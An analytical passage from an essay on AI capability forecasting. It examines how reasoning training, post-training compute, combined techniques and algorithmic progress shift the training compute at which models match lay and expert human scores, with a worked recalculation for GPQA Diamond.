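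One reply is that reasoning-trained models do better even with thinking off. Ord accepts this, but points out that Claude 3.7 still writes longer answers in that mode, so part of its lead comes from inference compute. After adjusting for length, he finds that reasoning training added 4 to 9 points.

Ord attributes to longer reasoning some points that the model could earn only because training had taught it to reason usefully for so long. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give Claude 3.5 the same number of tokens, perhaps through majority voting, and measure how much it improved. Until someone does this, the share due to training is uncertain, and Ord's figures for it are probably near the low end of the plausible range.

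The recurring cost may also matter less than it appears. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient way to solve a task that a model can solve at all, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price fell by a median factor of 73 a year for one collection of tests, although estimates vary enormously with the score chosen and the averaging method.

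Rising costs also have more than one cause. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. A later Redwood Research post estimates that, on tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, a model costs about 3 per cent of what a person would, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Length is measured by how long people take. At that price, a user could use about 30 times as much compute on a task before a person became cheaper.

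These replies are about whether the gains are affordable. Even if they are, a model that matches a specialist only by reasoning for 30 times as long needs a different crossing point from one that matches the specialist with a short answer.

### When post-training stops being cheap

Ho and Berg could plot reasoning models by their pretraining compute alone because post-training had added so little compute. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 article on GPT-5, most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In the article's rough example, a developer who would otherwise spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use new post-training methods to get the same performance while spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

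Developers responded by using much more compute for post-training. About four months after o1, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as it had for o1's. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports an Epoch AI analysis that put typical reasoning training at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest complete training runs exceeded 10²⁶. If post-training compute started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in eight months, assuming pretraining compute stayed the same. After that, it could grow no faster than the total compute available.

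Some models seem to have passed that point. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The article claims that this is now true of leading developers generally, but one disclosure is not enough to establish that.

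Devoting a larger share of compute to post-training can make sense. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew. Longer pretraining also made each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning more productive, and a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. This suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning grows with pretraining, which would narrow the human range. However, the result depends on how many attempts are allowed. For the larger chess models, extra pretraining often raised the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts more than reinforcement learning did.

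Once post-training takes a large share of the compute, pretraining compute is the wrong horizontal axis. Suppose post-training uses s times as much compute as pretraining, and the finished model matches a bare model with G times its pretraining compute. The saving in total training compute is then only

G / (1 + s),

if the bare model's own post-training is negligible. For a gain of 10, the formula gives:

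| Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Saving in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.9 times |
| Equal | 5 times |
| 9 times as much | none |

For the case in the last row, a chart of pretraining compute would still show the model reaching a human score with a tenth of the compute otherwise needed. The whole apparent gain would come from compute that the chart leaves out.

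Adding the two kinds of compute helps, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning usually costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. In its estimates of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent, because so much of it consists of generating answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time for the same number of operations. It is also unclear, as with Orca, whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training material.

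Even total training compute may not rank models correctly by performance. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train. If it did, a single rising curve cannot pass through both. To find the training compute at which reasoning models match people, researchers would need to plot performance against total training compute for a family of models with the same post-training methods and the same limit on thinking. They could then raise the limit and measure how much the compute needed to match people changed.

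## Combined gains and recalculated crossing points

Current models have usually had both instruction tuning and reasoning training, and they often work inside a scaffold with several tools. To estimate how far these techniques together lower a crossing point, forecasters need to know how the gains combine and which gains are already included in the yearly rates of progress they start from.

### Whether gains multiply

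Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques gives much less than the product of their separate gains, because several techniques that serve the same task probably bring diminishing returns. Multiplying even a few gains also soon gives an implausibly high number. On mathematics tests, they estimate gains of about 9 for chain of thought, 5 for fine-tuning on technical text, 26 for a verifier and 8 for training the verifier on individual steps. The product is about 9,400, or almost four orders of magnitude.

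Overlap between techniques is one reason to expect a combined gain smaller than the product of the separate gains. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, gains multiply if and only if the points that each technique adds to the score add up. Suppose a bare model scores 60 per cent and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. A calculator alone raises the score to 80, and so does a program that checks the model's working, so each has a gain of 10. If the two correct the same mistakes, the model with both still scores 80 and the combined gain is 10. If the checking program removes half of the mistakes the calculator leaves, the score is 90 and the combined gain is about 32. The combined gain reaches 100 only if the two correct entirely different mistakes.

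The combined gain from some techniques can exceed the product of their separate gains. Generating 100 solutions doesn't help a system that can't choose among them, and a verifier is useful only when there are several solutions to choose from. Each technique therefore has a gain of 1 alone, but together they had a gain above 26 on school mathematics.

Two gains can be multiplied when the second is measured on top of the first, with the same models and test. The gain of 8 for step-by-step training was measured against a system that already had a verifier. But it comes from OpenAI's later models on MATH, while the gain of 26 comes from GPT-3 on GSM8K, so their product of 208 does not describe any system that anyone has tested.

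A proper experiment would test a family of models with neither technique, with each one alone and with both. Davidson and colleagues found few studies that report both individual and combined results. The figures for AlphaCode, the programming system, come fairly close. Its developers added six techniques one after another to the version with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Techniques added so far | Problems solved |
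|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| An extra training objective (predicting masked words) | 6.6% |
| Tempering | 7.7% |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% |
| GOLD, a different way of learning from examples | 12.4% |
| Clustering of candidate programs | 12.2% |

Together, the six steps nearly doubled the share of problems solved. Two of them produced most of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score. The table cannot show what value conditioning would have achieved alone, or whether tags and ratings would have helped in a different order.

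The highest gains in the survey all come from combinations of techniques: more than 2,000 for Minerva with voting, 220 for WebGPT with several attempts and 3,900 for InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues have reasons to doubt each figure, so they put little confidence in the conclusion that combining techniques is very effective. The three cases also have some of the flattest scaling curves in the survey, which would produce high gains even if the techniques combined poorly.

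Forecasting how much future techniques will add is hard without a rule for combining gains. A new technique may add to the existing ones or replace one of them, as the LATS scaffold replaced simpler agents. Majority voting may be a one-time improvement, since there may not be a much better way to choose among answers, but models can keep learning to use more tools. Eli and Joel say their own forecast was meant as background for experiments and involved a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, lists one yearly rate for post-training alone, a factor of 3 taken from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

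### Effective compute and double counting

Many forecasts avoid the problem by estimating the effect of all improvements in methods at once. They use effective compute, which Ho defines as

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

The efficiency gain is relative to the methods of a chosen starting year. Suppose methods improve by a factor of 6 a year, and a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the starting year. The efficiency gain is 36, and the model has 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. A developer using only the starting year's methods would need that much training compute to match it.

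Suppose that reasoning training, with a gain of 10, arrived during those two years. If the yearly factor of 6 comes from data that include reasoning models, the two-year gain of 36 already includes the gain of 10, and everything else improved by a factor of 3.6. A forecaster who multiplies by 10 again counts reasoning training twice and gets 360, which overestimates effective compute tenfold. The forecaster could instead start from a rate for pretraining alone, such as the factor of 3 a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and add reasoning training separately, which gives 3 × 3 × 10 = 90. The difference between 36 and 90 reflects uncertainty about the rates.

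The gain from reasoning training is large enough for this to matter. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 at high effort scores 2.28. At the average slope they found within Meta's Llama families, that difference is equivalent to about 21 times as much training compute. Their central estimate is that better methods raise capability by about 0.3 a year at constant compute, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 equals more than a year and a half of such progress. Every model that advanced their capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

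It is less clear how much of this step their yearly factor of 6 includes. Calculating the factor requires each model's training compute, and developers have published little about post-training compute. Ho notes that three recent estimates include some post-training gains but may mostly reflect pretraining. Adding the full gain from reasoning training to such a rate would count part of it twice, but leaving it out might miss some of the gain. A forecaster can state which models the rate came from and do the calculation with and without the gain.

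Gains from distillation need to be treated separately because they raise effective compute for developers who are catching up, but not for the leading developer, who has no larger model to distill.

### How fast methods improve

The two groups of estimates that matter most here differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate at which better methods raise the capability of leading models. They left out distilled models and used the Llama families to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. The estimate depends heavily on the family used. It is a factor of 4 a year with LLaMA 2, 5 with the first LLaMA and 20 with Llama 3.1. Capability rose more slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the historical improvement to be explained by methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to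 exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how fast the training compute needed for an ability falls after some model has already reached it. He calls this *catch-up* progress. He divided the scores on an index that averages ten tests into levels. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median rate of decline in the compute needed was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was a factor of 57 a year.

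| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a given capability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | Leading models, mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's own guess) | 10 times (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
| Scher | 16 or 57 times | Catching up, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 |

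Scher's individual lines range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, and the steepest covers less than seven months. Annual rates calculated from short periods can be absurd, as Ho shows with another pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

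A commenter on Scher's post suspected that his result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute for the performance they got. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have prepared newer models more closely for the tests. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, so some of the compute saved in training is instead used each time a model answers. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

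Scher's rate applies to developers who follow the first one to match specialists. These followers can learn from the leader's model and know that the goal is achievable, so using the rate to predict when the first model will match specialists on a new test would probably put the date too early.

Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the transformer itself and the correction from the Chinchilla study, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He puts human feedback, reasoning training and tools in a separate category. He thinks these changes matter a great deal but are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency and do not belong in a yearly multiple of compute. Byrnes adds that he wrote the post quickly and has no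 experience of training language models.

Byrnes gives an example in which one cost figure combines several kinds of savings. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a small model called nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the chips for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. Only the better learning methods and data reduce the number of operations, by these guesses by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year.

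Byrnes also describes how a forecast can count the same growth in compute twice. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring the cluster back to 60 per cent. The developer might report a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but a forecaster who assumes all the new chips run at 60 per cent has already counted that gain.

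Scale can cause a similar error. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of work by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that most of the gain in pretraining efficiency over the past decade came from methods whose benefits grow with compute. If the transformer's advantage over older designs grows tenfold as training runs get larger, a statistical estimate of progress in methods also rises tenfold, even though nobody has invented anything new. The advantage is real at the larger scale, but it would stop growing if training compute stopped growing.

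Gains from post-training can be expressed as efficiency on tests that bare models can also pass. If a model with reasoning training scores as well as a larger model without it, the ratio of their compute is a meaningful number for that test. GPQA Diamond is one such test, since better pretrained models steadily score higher on it. Byrnes's objection that post-training cannot be expressed as efficiency is stronger for tools and scaffolds, which often make possible what no bare model can do.

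### Recalculating GPQA Diamond

whom OpenAI recruited for its 2024 report on o1, so it is probably the better specialist line.

The non-experts' score of 21.9 per cent is below chance, so it cannot be used to find a crossing point. A possible substitute is the 34 per cent that Rein and colleagues' non-experts scored on a broader set of GPQA questions. This is an imperfect measure of lay performance because the broader set was easier for non-experts, and those tested were well educated and had time to search the web.

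OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4o, so it is simplest to count in multiples of it. Two versions of GPT-4o scored about 49 per cent in Epoch AI's tests. Anson Ho and Arden Berg's curve for models without reasoning training, described earlier, reaches o1's score at nine times GPT-4o's compute, and OpenAI reported a score of 77.3 per cent for o1. These two points are enough to reconstruct an approximate logistic curve with a floor of 25 and a ceiling of 100. If p is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling, GPT-4o has p = 0.32 and o1 has p = 0.70. The steepness is then

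b = log(2.30 / 0.47) / log 9 ≈ 0.72,

where 2.30 and 0.47 are the values of p / (1 − p) for o1 and GPT-4o. On this curve, models without reasoning training reach 34 per cent at 0.18 times GPT-4o's compute, 69.7 per cent at 4.9 times and 81.2 per cent at 13 times.

To turn these multiples into FLOP, we assume that GPT-4o took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the common estimate for GPT-4. The table shows the crossing points for three possible gains, assuming each gain is the same at every score.

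| Human score | Gain of 1 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, 34% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²² |
| OpenAI's experts, 69.7% | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²³ |
| Rein and colleagues' experts, 81.2% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

The three gains lower the crossing points by zero, one and two orders of magnitude, and they span the range that Ho and Berg found for reasoning models across several tests. Ho and Berg estimate a gain of 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond. With that gain, reasoning models would match OpenAI's experts at about half of GPT-4o's training compute, and Rein and colleagues' experts at about 1.4 times that compute.

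The human range, from non-expert to expert, spans 1.4 orders of magnitude with OpenAI's experts and 1.9 with Rein and colleagues' experts. A gain of 9 equals 0.95 orders of magnitude, so on this test reasoning training was equivalent to between half and two-thirds of the human range. A gain of 100, or 2 orders of magnitude, would exceed the whole range.

The positions in the table are rough because they come from one published result of Ho and Berg's curve rather than an independent fit to many models. A wrong guess about GPT-4o's compute would also shift every entry by the same factor. The width with OpenAI's experts would be 0.9 orders of magnitude if the true curve reached o1's score at 4 times GPT-4o's compute instead of 9, and almost 2 if it did so at 20 times.

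The comparison between the gain and the width is more reliable. Both are distances along the same curve, so its steepness cancels:

gain / width = log(2.30 / 0.47) / log(1.48 / 0.14) ≈ 0.67.

The gain and the width are both in orders of magnitude, and 1.48 and 0.14 are the values of p / (1 − p) at the expert and non-expert scores. The ratio depends only on four test scores and the assumption of a logistic curve, so it can be calculated without knowing how much compute OpenAI used. Ho and Berg used a later version of GPT-4o than the two that scored 49 per cent. If that version scored three points lower, the ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.67. If the non-expert score were 30 per cent instead of 34, the ratio would be 0.52.

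Reasoning training may also have narrowed the range, but the ninefold gain was measured near the experts' scores, and nobody seems to have measured it for models near the lay line. If those models gained nothing, the width with OpenAI's experts would shrink from 1.4 orders of magnitude to 0.5. A mixed comparison, which applies the gain only at the expert end, would also give 0.5 even if the gain were constant. Two scores alone cannot distinguish a real narrowing from that mistake.

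Double counting would have a similarly large effect. Suppose a forecaster starts from the crossing point for OpenAI's experts, divides it by 6 for a year of progress, and then divides it by 9 for the gain from reasoning training. The crossing point falls by 1.7 orders of magnitude, more than the width of the range. If that year's progress already included reasoning training, more than half of the fall may be an error.

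This calculation works only for older models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, far above both human lines. The reconstructed curve is so flat there that going from 96 to 97 per cent, about two more correct answers, corresponds to using 1.5 times as much compute. Developers of the leading models have also mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use. A similar study of current models would need the developers' cooperation and a harder test with reliable human scores.

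### From compute to human ability

A different way to estimate the width starts from how much people vary. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose guess of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute came up earlier, bases it on several kinds of evidence. One is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
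|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT (university admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives roughly one standard deviation per order of magnitude. Most people who take these exams are students, but he applies the result to people within a profession. He acknowledges that mixing the two populations makes the estimate less exact.

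Greenblatt finds a similar rate among reasoning models. Performance in programming contests and on AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of the total. Total training compute may have risen much less than tenfold, so the increase in ability per order of magnitude of total compute could be much larger.

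Two other comparisons give higher rates. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives these less weight because he expects future progress to resemble the recent history of AI. He suspects that his rule predicts faster progress near the top of the human range than AI has shown. The rule also assumes that, for each order of magnitude, developers use part of the improvement to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. If they used all of it to improve quality, ability should rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

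A toy model by tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, relies entirely on brains. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17 per cent. Differences in brain volume, which roughly track neuron counts, explain at least 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores. To produce all the variation in intelligence, neuron counts would have to vary 1 / √0.05 ≈ 4.5 times as much, or by 76 per cent. In a population of ten billion, the most exceptional person would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, so this person would have

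1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 6

times as many effective neurons as the median person. If neurons correspond to a model's parameters, and efficient training increases data in proportion to parameters, six times the parameters require 36 times the compute, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

By Greenblatt's rule, the same 6.5 standard deviations would span 5.4 orders of magnitude. A tenfold gain would cover two-thirds of the range from median to genius in tickybob's model, but less than a fifth by Greenblatt's rule. Commenters on tickybob's post questioned the normal distribution, since test designers adjust intelligence scores to fit one. The comparison between neurons and parameters is also weak, because people with similar numbers of neurons can differ greatly in what they have learned. This matters especially for the gap between laypeople and specialists, much of which comes from training. Greenblatt's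 rule is at least based on the performance of actual models, but it describes differences within a profession, and the step from layperson to specialist may be larger.

The rule could mislead when applied to a post-training technique, because a compute-equivalent gain of 9 on GPQA Diamond may not carry over to the rest of a profession's work.

The rule also takes effective compute as its input, so adding a gain that is already included counts it twice. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much training compute and introduces a broadly useful technique with a gain of 10. Effective compute rises a hundredfold, and by Greenblatt's rule ability rises by 2.4 standard deviations. That would take a model from the median of a profession to about the best person in 120. A forecaster who multiplies the hundredfold increase by the technique's gain again gets 3.6 standard deviations, or the best person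 in about 6,300.
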